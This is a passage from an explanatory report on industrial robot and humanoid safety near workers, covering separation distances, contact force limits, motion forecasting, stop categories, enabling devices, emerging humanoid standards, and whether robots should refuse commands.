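|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
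| Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | about 0.66 m |

The worker's movement accounts for more than half of the 1.19 metres. Better brakes therefore reduce this distance in two ways, because the arm doesn't travel as far and she has less time to approach it.

These values are invented but realistic. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a safe distance of about 0.8 metres for a UR3, a small commercial arm, moving at 0.5 metres per second.

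The formula gives a misleading answer if the inputs are wrong. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a safe distance of only 0.236 metres, before most of the sensor allowances, for an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds. The calculation assumes the arm travels 5 centimetres while braking, but at full speed it would travel 25 centimetres if it slowed evenly. Correcting this raises the safe distance to about 0.44 metres.

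### The cost in floor space and speed

If the canteen arm can reach 0.8 metres from its base, it can run at full speed throughout only if people stay out of a circle almost 2 metres in radius. That circle covers 12.4 square metres of floor, while the arm can reach over only 2.0 square metres. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second shrinks the circle to 6.7 square metres, but each movement takes about four times as long.

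A cell that tracks people continuously can adjust the speed from moment to moment. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the distance formula round to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person who is a distance $S$ away:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT_r-v_h$$

Here $a$ is the robot's deceleration, and $C$ stands for all the allowances together. If the canteen arm always brakes as hard as it does from full speed, the formula gives these limits:

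| Distance to the worker | Highest speed towards her |
|---|---|
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.46 m | 0 |

At 0.46 metres the arm can't approach her, however slowly, because the allowances take up 0.3 metres and she could cover the other 0.16 while the arm was still reacting. If she moved at the close-range default of 2.0 metres per second, the arm would have to stop at 0.5 metres.

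This is a serious problem at the canteen table, where the worker's hands are usually within half a metre of the trays. Under speed and separation monitoring alone, the arm would do little until she left. The method is much better suited to jobs in which a person visits the robot occasionally, for example to bring it parts, than to jobs in which they work side by side.

### Limiting the harm from contact

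For closer work, engineers can use power and force limiting, which allows the arm to touch the worker occasionally but keeps the contact from injuring her. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* notes that this method has become much more important in practice and that robots using it usually work without fences.

A collision can be transient or quasi-static. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away, such as the worker's upper arm. In quasi-static contact, it clamps a part that can't move away, such as her hand between a tray and the table.

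As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the robot may touch a person while moving as long as the kinetic energy it transfers stays below a threshold. To turn this into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. A spring compressed with the highest acceptable force $F_{\max}$ stores the energy $F_{\max}^2/2k$. The energy available in a collision depends on the effective masses of the robot, $m_r$, and the body part, $m_h$, so the highest acceptable speed is

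$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r+m_h}$$

Clamping is much worse than a free impact because it raises the combined mass μ. Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and the worker's hand 0.6. If her hand is free, μ is 0.54 kilograms, because the light hand is knocked away before it absorbs much energy. If her hand is flat on the table, it can't recoil, and μ rises to 5 kilograms. The arm would then have to move at about a third of the speed to keep the force the same. The motors may also keep pressing after the impact, so the control system has to detect the clamping and react to it.

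What the arm carries also affects safety. IBF Solutions points out that the force limit is usually the stricter one for broad or padded surfaces, and the pressure limit for sharp edges. A padded arm that is harmless by itself could still cut the worker with the rim of a metal tray.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues expect speed and separation monitoring to often remain the better choice for fast work (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Engineers can also combine the two measures so that the arm moves fast while people are away and, when they come close, slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

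Bricher and Müller did this with a KUKA arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs there. A depth camera and a neural network located the worker. With the best of the four networks they tried, the arm finished its cycle more than 15 percent faster than with a laser scanner, and up to 35 percent faster than when it always moved slowly.

The researchers tested one person on one task and call the work a feasibility study. Their separation distance also leaves out most of the distance the arm travels while the computer processes the images and the arm slows down. Including all of that travel would require a larger separation, which would probably use up some of the 15 percent.

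### Forecasting what a person will do

Forecasting the worker's movements could let the arm work closer to her without slowing so often. *SERoCS* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this. A depth camera tracks the worker's joints. One neural network uses her movements so far to pick the most likely of several known ways of doing the job. At the canteen table, these might be clearing all the glasses first, or clearing and wiping one section at a time. A second network uses that plan and her recent positions to predict where her joints will go next. The software keeps adjusting this second network to the way she moves and estimates how uncertain the forecast is.

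*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that steers a robot arm around a person's hand by forecasting where the hand will be. At each step of the planned movement, the controller looks for a plane that separates the hand's forecast position from the whole robot arm. It also accepts only plans that end with the robot arm at rest. If the forecast is right, the robot arm can stop before any collision.

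If the forecast is wrong, the arm's only protection is a fixed margin that the engineers chose, and they don't report how often a hand would go beyond it. If one does, Lopez and colleagues rely on the arm's design to limit injuries. They describe the risk with modern arms as low, citing a 5 percent probability of serious injury in a collision at up to 2 metres per second, but that figure is not very reassuring unless collisions are rare.

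### Bounding the error of a forecast

Engineers use reachable sets to calculate how far a person might stray from the forecast. A reachable set contains every point that something could occupy within a given time. If the worker's wrist can't move faster than 2 metres per second, it must be within 20 centimetres of its starting point after 0.1 seconds, and within 60 centimetres after 0.3 seconds. The robot arm's set is much smaller because its software has the planned path. If the two sets don't overlap before the arm could stop, no contact is possible.

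This check still assumes the worst case, but it is less restrictive because it accounts for where the arm is going. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that the check lets a robot keep working with a person only about 20 centimetres away, provided that sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

Thumm and colleagues start from a program of this kind called SARA shield. At every control step, it plans the next short movement followed by a complete stop. If the sets don't overlap at any point in this plan, the arm goes ahead. Otherwise, the arm follows the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

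They then replaced the worst-case set for the person with a forecast. Two cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a neural network uses the last two seconds of movement to forecast the next 0.4 seconds. It also estimates how uncertain the forecast is for each joint.

Such an estimate can itself be wrong, so they corrected it by conformal prediction. This is a statistical method that sets the safety margin from the errors a forecaster made on examples it had not seen in training. For each example, the engineer divides the error by the uncertainty the network had estimated. The engineer then sorts these scores and takes the one at position

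$$\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil$$

where n is the number of examples, ε is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and 1 percent misses, that is the 990th smallest score. If this score is 3.5 and the network estimates an uncertainty of 2 centimetres for the worker's wrist, the margin is 7 centimetres. Her wrist will then be within 7 centimetres of the forecast position with a probability of at least 99 percent.

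The guarantee holds only if her movement is of the same kind as the examples. A higher target also requires more examples. Thumm and colleagues aimed for 99.99 percent, which requires at least 9,999 examples under the rule.

Tests of the system on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements, compared several ways of drawing the person's set. The last column gives an upper bound on dangerous failures at 99.999 percent confidence.

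| How the software sets the margin | Median volume of the set | Dangerous failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, separate conformal margin for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, one conformal margin for all joints and moments together | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast, network's own uncertainty without correction | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

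With separate margins, the typical set was 7.6 times smaller than in the worst case, and the failure rate stayed just below the performance level d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Without the correction, the bound is about one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The single margin gave the lowest failure rate, but its largest sets were about twice as big as the largest worst-case ones, so the arm would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

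Thumm and colleagues calculated the failure rate by multiplying the number of checks in an hour (900,000), the probability that a forecast fails, and the probability that a failed forecast leads to a collision. They estimated the last probability by placing failed forecasts at random around a simulated robot arm 265 billion times. Four placements ended in a collision that the check had missed. They also tested the system on a real arm, which always stopped before the person could reach it.

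The system is not ready for a factory, despite this impressive result. It has no backup if a camera or computer fails, so on its own it can't meet the design requirements that usually go with level d. It also handles only one person at a time. On the test recordings, joints left their sets 1.6 times in 10,000, above the target of once. This may be because the test recordings came from people who were not in the calibration recordings, which would also be true of a new worker at the canteen table.

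### Unusual movements and people who react

If a glass tips over, a worker may lunge to catch it. Few recordings contain a movement like this, and it could put her hand directly in the robot arm's path.

Thumm and colleagues added a monitor that checks for images and movements unlike the training data. When it finds one, the software briefly uses an earlier forecast instead, which reduced interruptions by 24 percent. But the monitor caught only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts in the test.

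Thumm and colleagues removed from the test every recording in which a part of the body moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the worst-case model excludes such speeds. A fast enough lunge would therefore defeat both methods. The "worst case" depends on a conventional limit on how fast people move, although it is still far more cautious than a forecast.

The random placement also makes a failed forecast as likely at the far end of the room as beside the arm. In the canteen, the worker lunges because of something on the table, where the arm is. Failures could therefore cluster near the arm, where they are most dangerous, and the true rate could be higher than the calculated one.

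It is harder to account for how people respond to the robot. The people in the recordings could not respond to the arm because the researchers added it afterwards. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, criticise forecasts that treat the robot as only an observer. Their own forecast depends on what the robot is about to do. It starts from the person's apparent goal and allows for a change of mind. People are more likely to choose a goal that is close to them and far from the robot's goal, and they prefer to keep the one they have.

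For example, the software might estimate an 80 percent chance that the worker is reaching for the glass on the left and a 20 percent chance that she is reaching for the one on the right. Suppose the arm is about to move left, and that this would make her give up the left glass half the time if she was going left, and switch to it one time in ten if she was going right. The probability that she ends up on the left is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent, so an arm that relied on the original 80 percent estimate would probably prepare for the wrong movement.

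Adapting to people can also make a robot harder to predict. Pandya and colleagues first programmed a simulated robot to disturb the person's intentions as little as possible, but the robot and the person both kept switching goals. They solved this by having the robot protect only the person's most likely goal. Worst-case methods avoid this problem because the ball around the worker's hand covers both glasses.

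### Slowing and stopping without explanation

If a visitor who has never seen the canteen arm walks towards it while looking at her phone, she is still safe as long as the sensors detect her and the arm stops in time. This is the great advantage of these measures over legible motion, which helps only people who watch the robot and understand it. None of the tests described here counted injuries, so the case for the measures depends on the mechanics, which are sound, and on the reliability of the sensors.

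The worker, however, can't see the protective field or the forecast. If a colleague passes behind the arm while she is looking at the trays, the arm may slow down for him. To her, it seems to hesitate for no reason, and she may misread the pause.

Lopez and colleagues had 111 people work with a robot arm that either slowed down or sped up as it avoided them. People rated the slowing arm as significantly more hesitant, about 2.5 against 2.2 on a four-point scale, and as weaker and rougher. Their ratings of how demanding the work was did not differ significantly. The researchers did not ask whether people could tell what the arm would do next.

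People preferred the arm that sped up, but a faster arm needs a longer protective separation distance unless it is moving away from the person. An engineer therefore can't simply let the arm accelerate near people to make it look more confident.

Starting again is the more dangerous moment. Many of the people in the accident records were hurt by a machine that had been standing still. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, which draws on an interview with Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, explains that speed and separation monitoring nevertheless assumes a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. A stopped arm is safe only while something keeps it stopped, and here that requires the sensors to keep detecting the worker. Bricher and Müller found that their software did not recognise people in certain poses. If the worker crouches to pick up a fork and the camera no longer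 detects her, the arm must not treat the space as empty.

Even when the sensors work perfectly, the arm can start moving again as soon as the worker steps back far enough, though she may have stepped back only to put a glass in the crate and be about to lean in again. Neither the distance formula nor the forecast includes a warning to her, so the engineer has to add one, such as a tone that sounds a second before the arm moves.

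## How people stop, correct and redirect a robot

Sensors can keep a robot arm away from the worker's hands, but they can't detect that she wants it to avoid some spilled soup, so she has to direct the arm herself. The table lists the main ways to direct a robot, from those that affect only its current movement to those that affect everything it does afterwards.

| Method | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it presupposes |
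|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone who can reach a button | Within about half a second of the press | The robot is safe when it stands still |
| Slow down | The worker, or a sensor | Within tenths of a second | The job can go on at a lower speed |
| Hold | The worker | When the robot reaches a position in which it can wait | Nothing important changes while it waits |
| Guide by hand | A trained worker holding the arm | At once, while she pushes | The arm is slow and responds to force |
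| Correct a step | A trained worker | Before the next step, usually within seconds | The worker and the software can pick out the same step |
| Assign a new task | A supervisor or trained worker | Seconds to minutes | The robot can do the task, and an engineer has assessed the risks |
| Set standing limits | Usually an engineer | Minutes to days to set up, then without delay | Somebody foresaw the danger |

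A stop button halts a robot arm quickly but doesn't tell its software what was wrong, so the arm may do the same thing again after it restarts. To correct a step, a worker has to give a specific instruction, such as "leave the tray by the window", and the software has to identify which tray the worker means. Some robots with learned policies accept such corrections in ordinary speech.

Standing limits take the longest to set up, but after that nobody has to react. If an engineer bars the arm from the strip of table nearest the worker, she never needs to stop it there. But a limit can remain after the reason for it is gone. If someone bars the arm from the middle of the table because of the soup and forgets to lift the ban, the trays there will pile up and people will think the arm is broken.

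### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to end a present or imminent danger. The button is red on a yellow background and stays down until somebody releases it. A safeguard such as a laser scanner triggers a protective stop.

The two stops also differ in scope. IBF Solutions explains that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, an emergency stop has to end all of the machine's hazardous functions, while a protective stop only has to end those its safeguard is meant to control. If a conveyor belt carries the full racks away from the canteen table, the emergency stop should halt both the arm and the belt, but a protective stop triggered by the scanner guarding the arm may leave the belt running.

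A normal stop ends work when nothing is wrong, for example at the end of a shift. It should leave the arm in a safe condition, without releasing its load. The new edition also requires a safety function for normal stops, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop instead. If a worker presses the emergency stop at the end of every shift, her colleagues may not rush to help when she presses it because her hand is trapped.

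### What happens to the power

Engineers also sort stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once. On most robot arms, springs then clamp the brakes onto the joints. Each joint brakes separately, so the gripper may leave its planned path.
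- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** also brings the arm to a controlled stop, but keeps the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power cut, because a motor that still has power could move again. A protective stop can also be category 2, which leaves the power on so that the arm can resume quickly when the worker steps back. A separate function then has to check that the arm is standing still and cut the power if it moves.

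A category 1 stop is gentler on a tray full of glasses than a category 0 stop because the arm slows smoothly along its path. But it depends on the motors and their control electronics, which may be what failed. Engineers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval, whether or not the arm has stopped.

### From the button to a standstill

Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 metre per second when the worker sees that it is heading for her other hand. As before, the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds. She can reach the stop button on the edge of the worktable. The table compares a stop she triggers with the button to one triggered by a sensor.

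| Stage | Stop by button | Stop by sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The worker notices and reacts | 0.25 s, 0.25 m | – |
| Her hand travels to the button | 0.50 s, 0.50 m | – |
| The signal reaches the brakes | 0.10 s, 0.10 m | 0.10 s, 0.10 m |
| The arm brakes | 0.30 s, 0.15 m | 0.30 s, 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.15 s, 1.00 m | 0.40 s, 0.25 m |

The arm travels a metre before the button stops it, and three quarters of that distance passes before the worker presses the button, so better brakes would barely help her. If the button is on a wall three metres away, walking there at 1.6 metres per second adds 1.9 seconds, and the arm will have finished its swing before she arrives.

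An emergency stop button is more useful when danger builds slowly, for example when a rack begins to tilt, or when the arm has already hit someone and could hit again.

### Enabling devices

Sometimes a person has to be close to a robot arm while it has power, for example to teach it where a new rack stands. The usual protection is an enabling device, a switch that the person must hold for the arm to move. It normally has three positions, and the arm can move only in the middle one, so it stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard. Designers added the third position because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

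This removes the slowest part of the button stop, because her hand is already on the switch. The arm also moves slowly in this mode. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, and with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, the arm travels about 6 centimetres while she reacts, 2.5 while the signal gets through and just over 1 while it brakes, for a total of about 10 centimetres instead of a metre.

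The enabling switch protects only the person holding it. If a colleague leans in from the other side to look at the rack, his safety depends on whether the holder notices him. He needs his own enabling switch, wired so that the arm moves only while both people hold their switches.

### Guiding the arm by hand

In hand guiding, the worker pushes the arm where she wants it to go. Typically, a protective stop keeps the arm still while she approaches. She then grips a handle that includes an enabling device, and the arm follows her hand. When she releases the handle, the arm stops.

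One common way to make the arm follow is to measure her push with a force sensor and have the motors imitate an object that is easy to move:

$$m\frac{dv}{dt}+bv=F$$

Here $F$ is the force of her push, $v$ is the speed of the handle, and the engineer chooses the apparent mass $m$ and the resistance $b$. If she pushes steadily, the speed settles at $F/b$. With a resistance of 80 newtons per metre per second, a light push of 20 newtons moves the arm at 0.25 metres per second. If she stops pushing, the arm coasts a distance of $mv/b$, which is 2.5 centimetres for an apparent mass of 8 kilograms.

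A lower resistance makes the arm more pleasant to guide but lets it coast further. With a resistance of 20, the same push would take the arm to 1 metre per second, and it would coast for 40 centimetres. The engineer also has to cap the speed, because a person who stumbles while holding the handle will push much harder than she means to.

Hand guiding lets an operator steer the robot's arm directly, without describing what she wants. But it works only where she can stand next to the arm, and she can't see what is behind it. She might push the arm's elbow into a colleague while watching the gripper.

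### Starting again

A restart interlock keeps a stopped arm still until a person deliberately allows it to move, even if the sensors no longer detect anyone. Many of the recorded accidents began with an unexpected start, so the interlock may well prevent more injuries than any improvement to how the arm stops.

To restart the arm, someone has to reset the stop and then give a separate start command, so that releasing the red button doesn't set the arm in motion. The reset control should be outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see the whole zone. At the canteen table, this would prevent a colleague in the kitchen from resetting the arm while the worker is crouching behind it.

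Speed and separation monitoring usually works without a manual reset, since a worker who had to press a button after every approach would get very little done. The engineer can omit the reset only if the sensors can still detect a person anywhere someone could be standing or crouching. A stop button does not replace lockout when someone has to reach into the machine.

### When a stop causes harm

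Suppose the arm has trapped the worker's fingers between a tray and the table. If she presses the red button, the brakes lock and the tray stays on her fingers. Someone then has to either release the brakes by hand, which can let the arm sink further, or use the motors to lift it. It would be better for the arm to back off a few centimetres when it detects the clamping.

Cutting the power can also make a robot drop its load. A suction gripper loses its hold when the pump stops, so a tray of glasses it is carrying could fall on a worker's feet. Engineers can avoid this with a gripper that springs hold closed, or a valve that traps the vacuum for a while.

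A robot can also stop in the wrong place. If a mobile robot stops in the only gap between the tables and the door during a fire alarm, its brakes may hold it there while people try to get out. It should move out of the gap before it stops.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers approve an "exit state" in advance for each action, which is the condition the robot should end up in if someone withdraws its permission to continue. A supervisor may withdraw permission even when there is no fault or hazard. For example, if the supervisor hands the table over to a human crew while a robot arm is lifting a tray, the arm should put the tray down. Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing this by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit state. The proposal is sensible, though it is easier to carry out for an arm with twenty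 known movements than for a robot that devises its own.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A category 0 stop can be the wrong response for a robot that balances on two legs. A robot arm bolted to the floor stays put when its power goes off, but a humanoid may fall on the person who pressed the button. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

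*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), from a study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, gives the fullest treatment of the problem. It reports that current humanoids average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If such a robot toppled like a rigid rod from a lean of 5 degrees, its head would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds at nearly 7 metres per second. A person beside it who reacted in a quarter of a second and walked away at 1.6 metres per second would get about 1.5 metres away, which is slightly less than the robot's height, so the robot could still hit them. A real robot would bend at the joints, so these figures are only a rough guide.

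The study group describes several ways to reduce the danger. When someone comes near, the robot could put both feet on the ground and stay practically still, in a posture from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The region to keep clear might have a radius equal to the robot's height and extend further in the direction the robot is moving. Prather and Keller offer this as an illustration, not as a recommended rule.

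Even this simple version needs a lot of room. If the robot takes one second to plant its feet and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the sensors have to detect her 3.2 metres away. That makes a circle of about 33 square metres, compared with 12.4 for the canteen arm at full speed. An outstretched arm or a tray in the robot's hands would make the circle larger. In a crowded canteen the robot may have no safe direction to fall, because falling away from one worker could mean falling onto another.

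A robot can also sit, kneel or squat into a pose it can hold without motors before its power goes off. This is a category 1 stop with a much longer controlled phase. The robot needs working joints, enough battery and a suitable floor, any of which may be missing when a stop is needed. If the robot still falls, soft surfaces, airbags and overhead gantries can limit the damage.

### What developers have shown

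According to *Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, the third generation of its humanoid robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, which created a new hazard because a fault in communication with it could make the robot fall.

In 2025 Agility Robotics announced further features for its robot Digit, including an emergency stop button and a category 1 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while Digit slows down and lose it afterwards, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

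Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different solution for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder told Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would shrink the fall zone considerably. Other companies have put the upper body on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom, so the robot stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

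These are the companies' own descriptions, not measured results, and their customers still keep people away from the robots. In July 2026 Digit was working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that the company has a laboratory prototype for work close to people and aims to sell such machines from early 2027. Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. That is weak evidence of how safe humanoids would be beside a canteen worker, because so few are at work and some of those are in cages.

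### What the IEEE group found missing

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather), the study group's leader recounts its 18 months of work. The group aimed to provide a roadmap for standards and did not write a standard itself. Its central finding is that there is no agreed way to measure how stable a humanoid is.

Researchers have several measures of stability, but most describe only the present moment, such as how close the robot is to tipping over. A robot that is about to lift a full rack needs a forecast of whether it will still be stable halfway through the lift. Prather and Keller therefore call for measures that look ahead, together with standard tests. In one test they propose, engineers push the robot off balance and record whether it recovers, how hard it lands and what pose it ends in.

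They also argue that the usual reliability grades don't suit balance. A grade such as performance level d is based on the hourly rate of part failures, but a robot can fall over on a wet floor without any part failing. They suggest measuring how often the whole manoeuvre succeeds. A humanoid that kneels safely 999 times out of 1,000 and has to kneel 20 times a day will fall about once every 50 days. Averaged over every hour of the day, that rate is more than 800 times the upper limit for level d, although a fall harms someone only if they are in the way.

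Tests also have limits, because a humanoid can face more combinations of tasks, floors and loads than anyone could test. A robot that passes a test with a box on a dry floor may still fall while carrying soup. Prather and Keller concede that nobody has shown that robots that do well in tests also do well in real work.

The group also collected 50 survey responses about how humanoids and people interact. The most common view about appearance was that people overestimate the abilities of robots that look human. These are opinions rather than observations, but the danger is plausible. A worker might stand too close to a humanoid, thinking it can catch itself as a person would, or might shout "stop" at one that responds only to a button.

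### ISO 25785-1, the standard in preparation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. ISO experts proposed it because no existing standard fully covers them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

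The draft covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea in *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, which makes stability the more practical criterion.

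By June 2026, ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft, to be followed by a wider round of comment and voting. According to Franklin, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish in about May 2028. The current draft covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover installing it for a particular job. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a factory canteen might qualify but a cafeteria in a shopping centre would not.

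*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the standards work, reports that the experts want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach could allow both Neura's collapse and Agility's controlled stop. But an inspector can check an outcome only by testing it, and Prather and Keller complain that many existing robot requirements are too loose to be useful. For example, a rule that a robot must "fall safely" would mean little without limits on where it lands and how hard.

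In *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, 李 (2026) reported for Chinese state television on 1 September that ISO had published the first international standard for testing how legged robots move, including on stairs and slopes and around obstacles. The standard deals with performance, so a good result does not prove that a robot is safe to stand beside.

### Buttons out of reach and lost signals

People have to be able to reach a robot's stop button safely, unlike the Ohio worker who had to reach under a vehicle for its switch. Humanoids make this problem worse. Prather and Keller point out that a person can use a button on the robot's body only when the robot is safe to touch. If the robot is swaying, anyone reaching for the button is standing where it could fall.

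A remote stop button lets the person stay at a distance but depends on a radio link. The button usually sends a regular message to confirm that nobody has pressed it, and the robot stops if the messages cease. Engineers have to decide how many missing messages the robot should tolerate. Suppose it expects 50 a second and the link randomly loses 1 in 100. A robot that stops after two missing messages in a row will stop needlessly about 18 times an hour. If it waits for five, this will happen about once in six years of continuous running, but the robot could respond 0.06 seconds later when someone presses the button, and at 1 metre per second it would travel another 6 centimetres in that time.

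In practice, losses come in bursts, for example when someone pushes a steel trolley between the button and the robot, so needless stops would be more common than this. Such a stop delays the canteen arm by a few seconds. A balancing robot must be able to reach a safe pose using only its onboard systems, because otherwise any radio fault could make it fall.

### Conflicting and mistaken commands

Two people may give the same robot conflicting instructions. The simplest rule is that a stop overrides everything else and the stricter of two limits applies. Engineers usually allow movement commands from only one place at a time, so that nobody in an office can start the arm while a worker is guiding it by hand.

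A rule that a stop command overrides every other command can still leave someone trapped. If a robot arm is backing away from a worker's trapped fingers and an alarmed visitor presses the emergency stop, the arm will freeze before the worker's hand is free. Such cases are presumably rare, and a rule with exceptions would be harder to remember in an emergency. It is better to keep the rule and teach people how to free a trapped hand.

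A remote supervisor may also disagree with a person on the spot. Prather and Keller expect supervisors mostly to monitor robots in orderly places, and to play an active part where people and unexpected events are common. There, they have to follow the surroundings through cameras, decide quickly and coordinate with the people nearby, and the group warns against overloading supervisors. The worker at the table can see her own hands better than the supervisor can, so her stop should hold until she or someone beside her agrees to the restart.

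People sometimes give a robot the wrong command. For example, if a robot arm faces a worker across a table, her left is its right, so when she says "left" it may swing towards her colleague. A light on the chosen tray before the arm moves would show her the mistake, but would delay the arm by perhaps a second. That delay is acceptable for a new task, but a stop command should never need confirmation.

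A bystander who sees the arm approach the worker's head should also be able to stop it without a password or training, but not to start it or give it a new task. This works for the canteen arm because a needless stop does little harm. Stopping a humanoid, however, could make a 66-kilogram robot fall, so the designer has to make the stop safe before offering it to everyone.

### Whether a robot should refuse a command

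Robots already refuse some commands. If a worker tells a robot arm to fetch a tray while a colleague's hand is beside it, a protective stop prevents the movement, and few people would want the arm to move. A robot can also delay a command for a good reason, as when a humanoid kneels before cutting its power.

The argument for letting a robot refuse an order is that people make mistakes and the robot sometimes has better information. Suppose a worker orders a robot arm to lift the far tray because she can't see that a glass is still standing on it. If the arm's camera can see the glass, refusing the order protects her and everyone else near the table.

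However, a robot that judges which commands to follow is hardest to direct when its judgement is wrong. A worker may press stop because the robot's camera has missed her colleague. Software that relies on the same camera would not detect the danger, so it could reject the command. Prather and Keller insist that people be able to override a humanoid's actions easily.

Refusals also lose their value if most of them are mistaken. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software detects 95 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly refuses 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it will refuse about 21, and only one of those refusals will be justified. After a few weeks, the worker will probably override every refusal without checking whether it is justified.

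A robot that wrongly refuses to move delays the work, but one that wrongly refuses to stop may sever a worker's finger, which suggests different rules for the two commands. It is reasonable to let a robot decline a command to move if it shows why, for example by lighting up a tray where someone has left a glass. It should not be able to refuse a command to stop. If it needs time to put down a load or kneel, engineers should set the maximum delay in advance and test whether the robot can reach a safe pose within that time.

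## How greater autonomy affects both properties

The worker at the canteen table spends much of her time giving orders if the arm waits for one before every lift. Letting the arm choose its own trays frees her to work on the glasses, but she no longer knows which tray is next and may have no chance to object before the arm moves. It is hard to say whether designers can avoid this loss of predictability and directability, partly because people use the word "autonomy" for two different things.

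### Two meanings of autonomy

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a machine's self-sufficiency, or how far it can work without help, from its self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient. NASA's Mars rover had little self-directedness, because engineers on Earth controlled it tightly.

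A designer can increase either of these without the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, named the problem that each combination tends to cause. At the canteen table, the combinations might look like this:

| | Arm needs a lot of help | Arm can do the job alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm acts only on orders** | Burden: the worker has to direct every movement | Underuse: the arm could clear the table but stands waiting |
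| **Arm acts on its own** | Over-trust: the arm picks its own trays and drops some | Opacity: the arm works well, but the worker can't follow what it is doing |

Opacity means that team members can't stay sufficiently aware of another member's state and actions. A robot arm can be opaque even when nothing is wrong with it, so a stronger gripper or a sharper camera will not make it less opaque.

### The ten levels of automation

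The best-known scale of autonomy comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. No machine of the time could do underwater work entirely alone, so Sheridan and Verplank described the possibilities between full human control and none. They also expected people to need better ways of interacting with computers as these became more capable.

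Later researchers usually cite a condensed version of the scale. Applied to the choice of a tray, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the arm's software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the worker decides and commands everything |
| 2 | Lists every tray the arm could lift |
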